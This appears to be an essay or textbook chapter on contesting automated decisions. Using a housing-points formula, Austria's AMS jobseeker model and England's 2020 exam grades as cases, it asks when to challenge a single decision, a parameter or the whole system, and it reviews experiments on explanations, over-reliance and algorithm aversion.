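Discrimination is also a ground for contesting a decision, an ethical one that Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, scored badly on personality tests for low-skilled service jobs. It would have helped him to know that a better score would have led to an interview, but he would also have had to show that his illness caused the score and didn't affect his work. By contrast, the statement "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" might be enough on its own. The employer isn't allowed to use race, even if it makes the prediction more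 accurate.

Finding the right counterfactual is difficult. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept her if she were a white man. So someone has to test the combinations of suspect features, and n features have 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 31 for five features. An operator who chooses which results to disclose can leave out the damaging ones. Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to query the model themselves, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. They would limit the number of queries, because with enough results someone could reconstruct the model or infer private data.

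Asking whether a different input would have changed one decision may reveal a problem that affects other cases. If changing only an applicant's race would reverse a decision based on a weighted sum, the weight on race isn't zero. That weight affects every other applicant too, and reversing one refusal would leave it in place.

### What contesting a parameter adds

When the housing office tested new weights on old applications, it found 60 people whom it had refused but would accept under them. Sixty separate appeals would probably have failed, because the office had applied its formula correctly to each file. The best argument for contesting a parameter is that one successful challenge helps everyone in the same position, including people who would never have appealed. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, similarly wants reviews of AI decisions to be able to correct rules as well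 as outcomes.

Contesting a single parameter also keeps the parts of the system that work. A may be glad that the office has a public formula instead of leaving decisions to whichever official is on duty, and a campaign to abolish the formula would put that at risk. A specific objection is also easier to act on, because councillors can vote on a new weight for local connection, while the office can't do much with the complaint that "the formula is unfair".

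*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a 2023 textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a real dispute of this kind. Johnson and Zhang studied rules for allocating housing assistance in the United States and found that housing authorities put veterans ahead of households especially burdened by rent, although helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic goal. The authorities rarely stated their reasons. A critic could demand a reason for that one priority without attacking housing assistance.

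The case for contesting a parameter is weaker when a program has learned the weights. As the textbook chapter explains, people who write a formula by hand argue about how much each criterion should count. When a program learns to predict a target, accuracy determines the weights, and people argue mostly about which target to choose. Someone who agrees that the office should predict arrears but wants a lower weight on income may be asking for worse predictions, and has to justify them. Changing one fitted number can also shift the errors onto other people, as with the kidney equation.

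### When no value would be good enough

Some objections would remain however well the operator set the parameters. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) raises several of them against systems that use machine learning to predict someone's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and studied eight systems closely, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child protection. They report at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight, and conclude that any such system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer can justify it.

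Some of the flaws would remain even in a well-tuned model. A correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. For example, if a court sets higher bail because a model predicts reoffending, this can itself make reoffending more likely. Predictions may also not be accurate enough. Epic, an American health technology company, claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 study that measured an AUC of 0.63, after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool.

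The system may also predict the wrong thing. The textbook chapter distinguishes a target that doesn't fit the system's goal from a goal that is itself objectionable. If a health system aims to help the sickest patients but predicts their costs instead of their needs, it can replace the target. But its goal may have been to save money all along. Cost would then be a good target, and a better model would only serve that goal more effectively, even though patients can reject it.

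Some flaws on the list don't call for abolition. The Public Safety Assessment, an American tool that helps courts decide whom to detain before trial, draws on data from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so the tool's thresholds lead to too many detentions. Officials there could correct at least part of this by resetting the thresholds to local rates. The critique also doesn't apply to rules that people wrote by hand, such as the housing formula, though it would apply to a machine-learned forecast of arrears. Human judgement, the alternative, needs the same scrutiny, since Wang and colleagues themselves describe it as noisy, costly and biased.

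In the 2024 journal version, Wang and colleagues reword their thesis to say that these concerns cause such systems to fail on their own terms. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, object that a system could succeed on those terms and still be illegitimate. Similarly, being able to manage a friend's money better than the friend does doesn't give someone the right to take it over. They distinguish who may hold power from how and for what ends it is used, and argue that accuracy, fairness and efficiency can't settle who may hold it.

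Stone and Mittelstadt consider what could give an automated decision system legitimate authority. Consent rarely works for important decisions, because people can't refuse. A defendant, for example, can't choose a court that doesn't use risk scores. Reasons that everyone could accept tend not to settle questions as detailed as how to balance two kinds of error. Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives citizens equal influence over the decision. On this view, a weight of 0.2 chosen by an elected council has an authority that the same weight chosen by a contractor would lack. They add that many employers and lenders already have legitimate authority, so they focus on cases where automation gives power to someone new or changes what the power can do.

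Finally, it may be impossible to reach an acceptable value, as with the film rating that no change of edge weights could lower to 0.3.

### Whether small corrections prop up a bad system

The textbook chapter warns that debating fair shares within a fundamentally unjust institution at best wastes time and at worst helps to prop up the institution. For example, making the error rates of facial analysis more equal between racial groups doesn't answer people who object to the technology because governments or companies may use it for oppression. The chapter adds that many firms find it relatively easy to equalise results between groups without addressing legitimacy. Discussing Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, Abiri similarly argues that good procedure can legitimise how Meta moderates speech but not its power to do so.

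The obvious reply is that people need relief while the system still exists. A family facing a benefit inspection next month can't wait for a campaign to succeed. An argument by Stone and Mittelstadt gives this reply a basis in principle, although they don't use it that way. They argue that it was permissible to enforce the law against murder in apartheid South Africa, even though the regime was illegitimate and remained so. By the same reasoning, a critic can ask an illegitimate system to treat people less badly without conceding its right to decide. Detailed criticism can also help end a system, as the French claimants hoped when they cited the benefit score's criteria as evidence that it should be stopped.

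This reply doesn't remove the danger entirely. Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish being legitimate from being seen as legitimate, and a correction can make a system look more legitimate without making it so. Councillors who hear that the office has lowered a controversial weight may conclude that the problem is solved. It seems reasonable to accept a correction that helps people now and leaves critics free to keep challenging the system, and to refuse one that requires them to endorse the system or stop collecting evidence about it.

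### Austria's model of jobseekers' chances

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, commissioned a model to estimate each jobseeker's chance of finding work. In 2018 the company that built it published a description, including the coefficients of an example version. The model adds the coefficients that apply to a person and converts the total s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). These are some of the coefficients:

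| Characteristic | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Care responsibilities (counted only for women) | −0.15 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Completed apprenticeship | +0.28 |

The AMS put people in the high group if they had at least a 66% chance of working for 90 days in the next seven months, and in the low group if they had less than a 25% chance of working for 180 days in the next two years. Everyone else went in the middle group. The AMS planned to concentrate expensive support, such as training, on the middle group and send the low group to cheaper services. Counsellors could change a classification.

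After publication, critics objected specifically to the negative coefficients for women, carers, older people and people with health problems. The AMS replied that the model described disadvantages in the labour market and didn't create them. That may be true, but whether the AMS should use those disadvantages to decide who gets training is a separate question.

Deleting the coefficient for women would have had mixed results. It would have raised a woman's estimate by at most 3.5 percentage points. Women with a short-term estimate between about 63% and 66% would have moved from the middle group to the high group, where they would get less support. If the long-term model had a similar coefficient, women with a long-term estimate between about 22.5% and 25% would have moved from the low group to the middle group and gained support. Critics who wanted more people to get training would have done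 better to contest the 25% limit, because lowering it would only have moved people up from the low group. The AMS could have lowered the limit without changing the model, if it had found the money.

Other objections could not be met by changing a coefficient or limit. The model predicted who would find work, not who would benefit from training, and someone with a 20% chance of finding work might gain more from a course than someone with a 60% chance. Fixing this would have required a different target and evidence about what training achieves. Doris Allhutter and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020) that the system implemented a policy of austerity, which is an objection to its purpose.

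The AMS's legal right to use the model was also in dispute. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using it from January 2021, because it saw no sufficient legal basis for this kind of profiling of jobseekers. A federal court lifted the ban that December. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside and sent the case back, because the lower court had not properly examined whether the score in practice determined what counsellors decided, a question that changing the model's coefficients could not have settled.

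### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of Covid-19. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools to submit a grade for every pupil in each subject and to rank the pupils. For classes of more than about 15, Ofqual used only the ranking. It took the grades that the school's earlier pupils had achieved in the subject, adjusted them for how this year's class had done in previous exams, and assigned them in rank order. Classes of about five or fewer received their teachers' grades, and those in between received a blend of the teachers' grades and the calculated ones.

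Suppose nobody at a school had got better than a C in chemistry for three years. The best pupil in a class of twenty would probably get a C too, unless her class had much stronger earlier results than previous classes had. Her own work could improve her rank but would have almost no effect on which grades were available.

On 13 August pupils received their A-level results, which decide most university places. About 39% of the grades were lower than the ones teachers had submitted. Private schools, which tend to have smaller classes, kept more of their teachers' grades, which were generous on average. After four days of protests, the government and Ofqual gave pupils the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. The share of A and A* grades rose to about 38%, compared with about 25% in 2019.

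Ofqual could have reduced the advantage of small classes by changing a parameter, for example by adjusting the grades their teachers gave to allow for typical generosity. Pupils' main objection, that their grades depended on what other people at their school had achieved, was harder to meet. Giving the school's record less influence would have weakened this objection without removing it. It would also have produced more high grades, which conflicted with Ofqual's aim of keeping results in line with earlier years.

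To remove the complaint completely, Ofqual would have had to eliminate the influence of the school's record. It could have done this with an existing parameter, the share of the teacher's grade in the blend. Setting that share to 100% for every class would have given almost the same results as the withdrawal. Since that setting would have left nothing of Ofqual's calculation, it is more accurate to say that the withdrawal ended the system than that it changed a parameter.

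Individual appeals were a poor alternative to replacing the grading system. Ofqual had lowered around 280,000 A-level grades, and nearly all the pupils affected could argue that the system had ignored their own work. When a system leaves out the most relevant evidence about almost everyone, reopening cases one at a time is a slow way of replacing it. Just before results day, the government promised that pupils could appeal using their mock exam marks. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and suspended them within hours.

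Withdrawing the grades also caused problems. Some teachers had been more generous than others, so pupils at optimistic schools gained, and universities had to find places for many more qualified applicants than they had expected. People who want to end a system should compare it with what will actually replace it, though these problems don't show that Ofqual should have kept its grades.

### Questions for choosing a target

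A person who has been refused can work through the following questions in order. Questions about the individual case come first because appeals often have short deadlines, and contesting the decision, a parameter or the whole system doesn't prevent the person from contesting the others.

1. Would correcting a fact, or adding evidence that the system ignored, change the result? If so, contest the decision.
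2. If the system relies on an estimate, would equally accurate models disagree about this person? If so, contest the decision, and ask at least for a human review.
3. Does the operator lack the authority to decide this way, or is the system's purpose unacceptable? If so, contest the whole system.
4. Does the system predict the wrong outcome, or predict so poorly that the realistic alternative would do better? If so, contest the whole system, unless the operator is willing to replace the target.
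5. Does the complaint come from a value that affects other people in the same way, and is there another value that the operator could set and that one could defend to those who would lose by it? If so, contest the parameter. A, whose file is correct and who accepts that the council may ration homes by points, arrives here.
6. Does every available value either leave the objection standing or, as in England, leave nothing of the system? If so, contest the whole system.

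## What explanations do to trust and reliance

Suppose the housing office sends each proposed refusal to a caseworker, who can sign it or send it back. If the office prints the applicant's points beside the result, she might sign the sound refusals and question the others. Researchers have often tested whether explanations help in this way by giving people advice from a program, showing only some of them an explanation, and comparing the groups' decisions. Participants can follow or reject the advice, but they can't change the program.

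### How to tell whether trust is calibrated

Suppose a program gives the caseworker yes-or-no advice on 100 cases, and researchers know the right answers.

| Advice | Cases | She follows it | She rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Wrong | 20 | 12 | 8 |

Her under-reliance is the share of right advice that she rejects, 8 out of 80, or 10%. Her over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that she follows, 12 out of 20, or 60%. She misses most of the program's mistakes, even though she follows 84% of its advice overall, which looks sensible for a program that is right 80% of the time. A colleague who followed all 80 right answers and only 4 wrong ones would also follow 84% of the advice, but with an over-reliance of 20%.

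Her accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer, so she gets 72 + 8 = 80 cases right. She would also have got 80 right by signing everything unread, because the 8 mistakes she catches only offset the 8 correct answers she rejects.

A questionnaire wouldn't reveal this either. She could rate her trust in the program "eight out of ten", which would match its accuracy exactly, and still follow 60% of its mistakes. One rating can't show whether her trust varies from case to case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured over-reliance, under-reliance or something similar. Twenty of them also collected ratings, such as trust or confidence, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that these don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone may trust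 a system highly because it tends to agree with them.

Comparing two overall numbers has the same weakness even if one of them comes from behaviour. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimates a user's trust, mainly from how often the user accepts its answers, and compares this with an estimate of its own trustworthiness. By that kind of test, a caseworker who accepts 84% of a program's outputs would look well matched to it if the program is 80% accurate. After 15 trial sessions, Ding and colleagues concluded that the comparison should use the underlying evidence instead of two summary figures.

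Over-reliance can also be misleading, because the caseworker might have made the same mistakes without any advice. Ten of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review therefore take account of what people answered before they saw the advice. Suppose the caseworker had first answered alone and been right in 60 of the 80 cases where the advice was right, and in 10 of the 20 where it was wrong. Two further measures then become available:

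- Relative AI reliance is how often she switches to right advice after a wrong first answer. She does so in 12 of 20 cases, or 60%.
- Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps a right first answer against wrong advice. She does so in 8 of 10 cases, or 80%.

The advice misled her in only 2 of the 12 cases where she agreed with the program's mistake. In the other 10, she had already reached the same wrong answer. Most of her 60% over-reliance rate therefore comes from her and the program finding the same cases difficult, rather than from gullibility.

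Estimates of over-reliance are also imprecise when the program is accurate, because it makes few mistakes to test people on. If people follow 12 of 20 wrong answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Researchers often address this by choosing harder cases than the program normally receives, so its accuracy in their experiments may not match its everyday performance.

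### Confidence scores and bar charts

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, using facts such as age, occupation and marital status from US census records. Each person made 40 predictions. The researchers drew the cases evenly from five levels of a program's confidence, between 50% and 100%. The program was right on 75% of these cases, and the participants were right on 65% before they saw any advice.

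Half the participants saw a confidence score, which showed how often the program was right about similar people, such as 8 times out of 10. They chose the program's answer over their own more often when the score was above 80%. Participants who didn't see the scores relied on the program about equally at every confidence level. The scores therefore improved calibration, even when participants had to hand over a decision without seeing the program's prediction.

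Final accuracy didn't improve, however. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people also struggled with the cases the program often got wrong. If a program is right 55% of the time on the hardest cases and a caseworker is right 52% of the time, she has good reason to distrust it, but replacing its answers with her own wouldn't improve accuracy.

In a second experiment, nine new participants saw a bar chart of how much each fact had raised or lowered the program's estimate, which is close to what A would get from a list of points. Zhang and colleagues hoped that evenly balanced bars would warn people not to rely on the program in doubtful cases. But participants relied on it about as much at every confidence level, and their accuracy didn't improve. Nine people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Still, the chart showed only what the program had counted and gave participants nothing to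 check that against.

Explanations had looked more useful in an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, which Zhang and colleagues discuss. In that experiment, explanations made people more accurate at detecting deceptive text. But the program was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%, little better than guessing, so anything that persuaded people to follow the program more often would have raised their accuracy. The explanations made them accept both right and wrong advice more often.

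### Visible weights and a flat with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiments that come closest to showing people a system's weights. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated what New York apartments had sold for, with help from a model that predicted the price as a weighted sum of its inputs. Some saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group saw the weights and half saw only the predictions. For typical apartments, all participants received the same prediction, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was displayed.

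People who saw two weights were best at guessing what the model would predict. In the first experiment, they also rated their confidence in it a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who saw a model with eight hidden weights. But their own estimates followed the model no more closely. Following it more closely would have helped with typical apartments, where people who adjusted its predictions usually made them worse.

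The researchers also tested whether people would notice a bad prediction, using an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

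Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, even though anyone who read the weight could have worked out that three bathrooms were adding more than a million dollars to the predicted price. Two further experiments support this explanation. When participants estimated every price before they saw the model, those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

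The harm from visible weights appeared mainly with an extreme, invented apartment, and a single sentence removed most of it, so these results don't show that visible weights are harmful in general. The fault was also hard to find in the weights, because the model had no way to compare bathrooms with bedrooms. But a housing office can't assume that a caseworker who sees the weights will notice when they don't suit an applicant.

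### More trust in right and wrong advice alike

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help when an AI system is about as accurate as the people it advises. Participants judged the tone of beer and book reviews, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. A person and the system together did better than either alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice whether it was right or wrong.

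Following more of the advice can leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose an explanation persuades the caseworker to follow 4 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. Her under-reliance falls from 10% to 5% and her over-reliance rises from 60% to 80%. She now follows 92% of the advice instead of 84% and would probably report more trust, but she still gets 80 of the 100 cases right.

Evidence that explanations increase trust is of limited use. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Results varied between studies by much more than chance would produce, so an office can't assume its own explanations would have the average effect.

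Two thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. The pooled figure doesn't separate trust in trustworthy systems from trust in untrustworthy ones, and a correlation of 0.2 would be good news only if the extra trust went to reliable advice rather than mistakes. Atf and Lewis recommend making systems more trustworthy over trying to raise trust directly.

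### When people bother to check

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Some researchers had blamed over-reliance on fixed habits of thought. Vasconcelos's team ran five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system.

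A maze suits this question because a path drawn through it is an explanation that people can easily check. If the path crosses a wall, the answer is wrong. In easy mazes, the drawn path made little difference to over-reliance because people could find the exit themselves with about the same effort. In hard mazes, it reduced over-reliance because tracing the path was much quicker than solving the maze. Explanations that were harder to read helped less. People also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more for a right answer.

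On this account, the bar charts in the income experiment failed because they didn't make checking any easier. Participants still had to use the same facts to work out whether a stranger earned more than $50,000.

It can also help to make people think before they see the advice. In the apartment experiments, people dealt better with visible weights after making their own estimates. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that forced people to engage, for instance by making them answer first. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance more, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An office that chose the display its caseworkers preferred could therefore end up with one that reduces over-reliance less.

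Later work broadly supports these findings. Raees and Papangelis's review lists forcing designs and second opinions among the methods that improved reliance. It lists explanations based on a case's features or on similar cases, and displays of the system's uncertainty, as having no effect. Each of these conclusions rests on one to three experiments, and *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports a more favourable result for similar cases. It describes two experiments by Chen and colleagues, one on predicting income and one on classifying text, in which similar examples were the only form of explanation that improved people's overall performance.

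Similar cases might work better than bar charts because they add outside evidence. A caseworker who sees that the office accepted two applicants much like A can ask what was different about A. She would learn less if the office had treated all three badly.

### Warning people about a system's limits

Another approach is to tell people in advance where a system goes wrong. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this with 418 people in the United Kingdom, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex and region. Participants looked at 15 pictures of skin marks, each shown with an AI system's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that result was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. They then rated their trust in the prediction and guessed how accurate it was.

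Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions. A second group saw examples in which the system was confident, a third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that blurring, rotating or brightening a picture could greatly change the score even though the skin mark was the same.

The warning had a small and inconsistent effect. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the system's actual performance, using six standards of performance. After they adjusted for differences such as people's general tendency to trust AI, the group that received the warning differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six standards for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. A questionnaire about trust in the whole system showed no lasting difference.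 Ratings also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 pictures.

Which 15 pictures people saw seemed to matter far more than the information they were given beforehand, accounting for about 31% of the variation in calibrated trust compared with about 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed how well the system was doing, but the 31% may exaggerate this because calibrated trust also depends on how accurate the system was in each set. If two people both rate their trust at 70%, but one saw the system get 11 out of 15 pictures right and the other saw it get 8 right, their ratings are 3 and 17 points away from its accuracy. When Ventura and colleagues looked at the ratings themselves, the choice of pictures accounted for only 6% of the variation.

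The study measured what people said about each prediction, not whether they acted on it, and the participants had no patient to treat or appointment to book. It gives little support to the idea that a paragraph about limitations at the top of a decision letter would calibrate readers' trust. A warning also has to apply to the case at hand. Knowing that blurred pictures cause errors is much less useful to someone who can't see whether a picture is blurred.

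### Confident wording and missing steps

Many systems now explain their decisions in sentences, which can be convincing even when the reasoning is flawed. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and description of one situation, an AI system's verdict on whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also varied the wording from hedged ("might", "perhaps") to confident ("clearly", "without doubt").

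| Explanation | Share who reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers can find a missing step in an explanation only by thinking of it themselves, whereas a contradiction or an invented detail appears in the text. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common fault in explanations that six AI models wrote without interference. People who missed a fault trusted the system about as much as people who had read a sound explanation.

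Confident wording made readers less likely to report an error. Among people who read hedged explanations, 50.4% reported one, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 40.5% for confident wording. Stated trust and agreement with the verdict hardly changed, so a trust questionnaire alone would have shown almost no effect. These percentages appear to include the sound explanations, where reporting an error was a mistake. Some of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms, although Park and colleagues say the effect was strongest for missing steps.

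People who agreed with a verdict tended to trust the system more and to find fewer errors in its reasoning. Agreement may make readers less careful, or noticing an error may make them agree less, and the study can't separate the two. Either way, a caseworker who already thinks A should be refused is probably not the best person to find a flaw in the reasons.

### Less trust, but the same reliance

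Evidence can make people more cautious without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) studied 26 scientists and engineers at NASA who used a language model to help them revise draft text about research papers. Each did one task with an ordinary display that cited sources and another with PaperTrail, which breaks the model's answers into separate claims and matches each claim to evidence in the papers. PaperTrail also marks unsupported claims and shows relevant claims that the answer left out.

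After using PaperTrail, participants rated their trust in the model at 3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22 after the ordinary display. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft people kept, from 0 for a complete rewrite to 1 for no changes. The averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The participants' comments suggest that time pressure was one reason for this. The researchers had asked them to aim for about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and more than half of them mentioned the lack of time. One said the time limit had led them to depend on the AI more and check it less. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use. A detailed explanation might likewise lead a caseworker with forty refusals to sign in a morning to doubt the system but sign anyway.

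With 26 participants, the study could have missed a modest change in reliance. Its measure also counts how many words people changed, regardless of whether the changes were correct. Someone who corrected the one false sentence in a page would score close to 1, almost the same as someone who had read nothing. Martin-Boyle and colleagues can therefore say that people edited about as much as before, but they cannot rule out that people caught more errors.

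Evidence from outside the system can still help its users. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while verifiable sources reduced over-reliance on the wrong ones.

### Which faults a reader can catch

The experiments suggest that explanations help when readers can check them, checking takes little effort, and the fault appears in what readers see. A path through a maze meets all three conditions. The income charts gave people nothing to check, PaperTrail took too long to use, and the explanations with missing steps hid the fault. Whether an explanation would help A depends on what has gone wrong.

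| Possible fault in A's refusal | Do the printed points show it? | What checking requires |
|---|---|---|
| The office added the points wrongly | Yes | Adding three numbers |
| The office recorded the wrong application date | Only if it prints the date too | Comparing the date with A's letter |
| A couldn't register during two years in hospital | No | Asking A |
| Local connection counts for too much | They show what it counts for, not what it should | Deciding what it ought to be worth |

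The office could make some of these faults easier to find by printing the application date beside the waiting-time score and giving caseworkers a short list of facts that the formula ignores, such as time in hospital. Some indirect evidence supports such lists. Park and colleagues asked AI models to look for the same planted errors, using either a general question about errors or a description of the kinds of error to look for. The models found 31% of the missing steps with the general question and 79% with the description, without raising more false alarms. The researchers didn't test whether a list would help people as much, though the note about the unusual apartment did help people.

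Having the caseworker write down her own view before she sees the total would also help. This takes time, so the office might do this only for applicants near the threshold or with very uneven scores, where her judgement is most likely to matter.

### Weights that have no right answer

A cares about the last row of the table, but most of these experiments provide little direct evidence about it. Researchers can calculate over-reliance only if they know which advice is wrong. Census records show what someone earned, and the researchers in the skin study knew which marks were melanomas, but the weight on local connection is a normative input, so there is no right answer to compare it with. For the same reason, the office couldn't print a confidence score beside it.

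The moral judgements that Park and colleagues used come closer. They had a list of approved verdicts, but they mainly measured whether people noticed a fault in the reasoning, and a contradiction is a fault whatever one thinks of the verdict. The apartment experiments also measured how well people could predict what a model would do, which needs no right answer. A caseworker has to be able to predict how the formula would treat two applicants before she can say whether she agrees with it.

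Researchers could also compare the weights with people's own priorities. Suppose a caseworker says, before she sees the formula, that 10 points of need should count as much as 50 points of local connection, but the office's weights treat 10 points of need as equal to only 25. If she reads the weights and doesn't object, she has missed a conflict with her own view, which is similar to over-reliance. If she objects to weights that match her priorities, that resembles under-reliance. The comparison would be rough, because people waver on difficult trade-offs, as the kidney surveys found. Some would also have good reasons to change their minds after seeing the formula.

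The findings about attention probably do apply to weights. Too many numbers, confident wording and a lack of time affect how carefully people read, presumably whether the numbers are estimates or judgements. An office that publishes its weights in a long table, with a paragraph on how carefully it chose them, may therefore get fewer objections without having better weights.

Refused applicants may read explanations more carefully than the participants in these experiments, who were never the subject of the advice. Participants in the maze studies checked more when a right answer paid more, and A could gain a home. A also has a motive to find fault with any weight that led to the refusal. A is therefore more likely than the caseworker to notice that local connection has a weight of 0.2, but the caseworker may be better able to judge whether A's objection is fair to B.

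## What the power to adjust does to trust and reliance

Participants in those experiments could only accept or reject a program's advice. In other experiments, people could also change something, which often made them more willing to use the program. Whether this finding supports letting A contest a weight depends on what those people could change.

| What a person may change | Example from the housing office | Whose cases it affects |
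|---|---|---|
| An output | A caseworker raises A's total from 56 to 60 | A's |
| An input | The office corrects A's application date | A's |
| The training data | An analyst leaves out one careless officer's files before fitting the weights | Potentially everyone's |
| The choice of model | The council picks one of two formulas | Everyone's |
| A weight | The office moves 0.067 of weight from local connection to need | Everyone's |

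Only an experiment of the last kind directly tests what happens when people change a parameter. The best-known experiments are about outputs.

### A few percentiles of control

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm that forecasts better than they do, once they know it makes mistakes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether letting people alter the algorithm's forecasts would reduce this reluctance.

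In their first study, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 high school students on a maths test. They could choose to use a statistical model's forecasts, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept all the model's forecasts or none, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did. The groups with some control also made smaller errors, because more of their members used the model.

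How much people could adjust the forecasts made little difference to whether they chose the model. In a second study of 816 people, 47% chose a model they couldn't change. The share rose to 71% when they could adjust forecasts by 10 or 5 percentiles, and to 68% when they could adjust them by only 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can correct little of an average error of 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some say in the forecast more than the power to correct it. The effect also applies to forecasts made by people. In a further experiment, permission to adjust forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

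A third study, with 818 people, looked at what happened after people had used the model. In the first ten forecasts, some people had to accept the model's answers and others could adjust them. Those who could adjust them were more satisfied. For the next ten forecasts, 30% of them chose to use the model unaltered, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept it. (The second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they hadn't found out how badly they would have done.)

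In the first round, people who could change the forecasts as much as they liked made larger errors than people who had to accept them. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore favour allowing limited adjustments. They accept that these will often make the model's forecasts slightly worse, because otherwise many people won't use the model at all.

### Forecasting bike rentals

Dietvorst's participants couldn't see how the model worked, so the study left open whether seeing how it worked would make them equally willing to use it. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested this with 280 people, who predicted how many bikes customers would rent in a given hour, using the weather, the time and the type of day. Rentals ranged from 0 to 1,000 and averaged 190. The researchers told everyone that the model's predictions were off by 80 rentals on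 average, and paid a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy.

About half the participants saw charts of how the model treated each fact, with a separate curve for each because the model was additive. The rest weren't shown how it worked. Participants also differed in how far they could change the predictions. One group had to choose between using the model's predictions unchanged and forecasting alone. A second group had the same choice, but those who chose the model could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes. A third group didn't have to choose, since its members saw every prediction and could change it freely.

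| Group | Chose the model | Average error, in bikes |
|---|---|---|
| Could not adjust | 51.1% | 128.3 |
| Could adjust by up to 50 | 73.9% | 109.5 |
| Could adjust freely | No choice offered | 100.0 |
| Model hidden | 60.2% | 115.9 |
| Model visible | 63.9% | 108.8 |

The last two rows divide the same people by whether they saw the charts. Adjustability had a statistically significant effect on both choices and errors, while visibility had no significant effect on either. The effect of adjustability didn't seem to depend on whether people could see the model.

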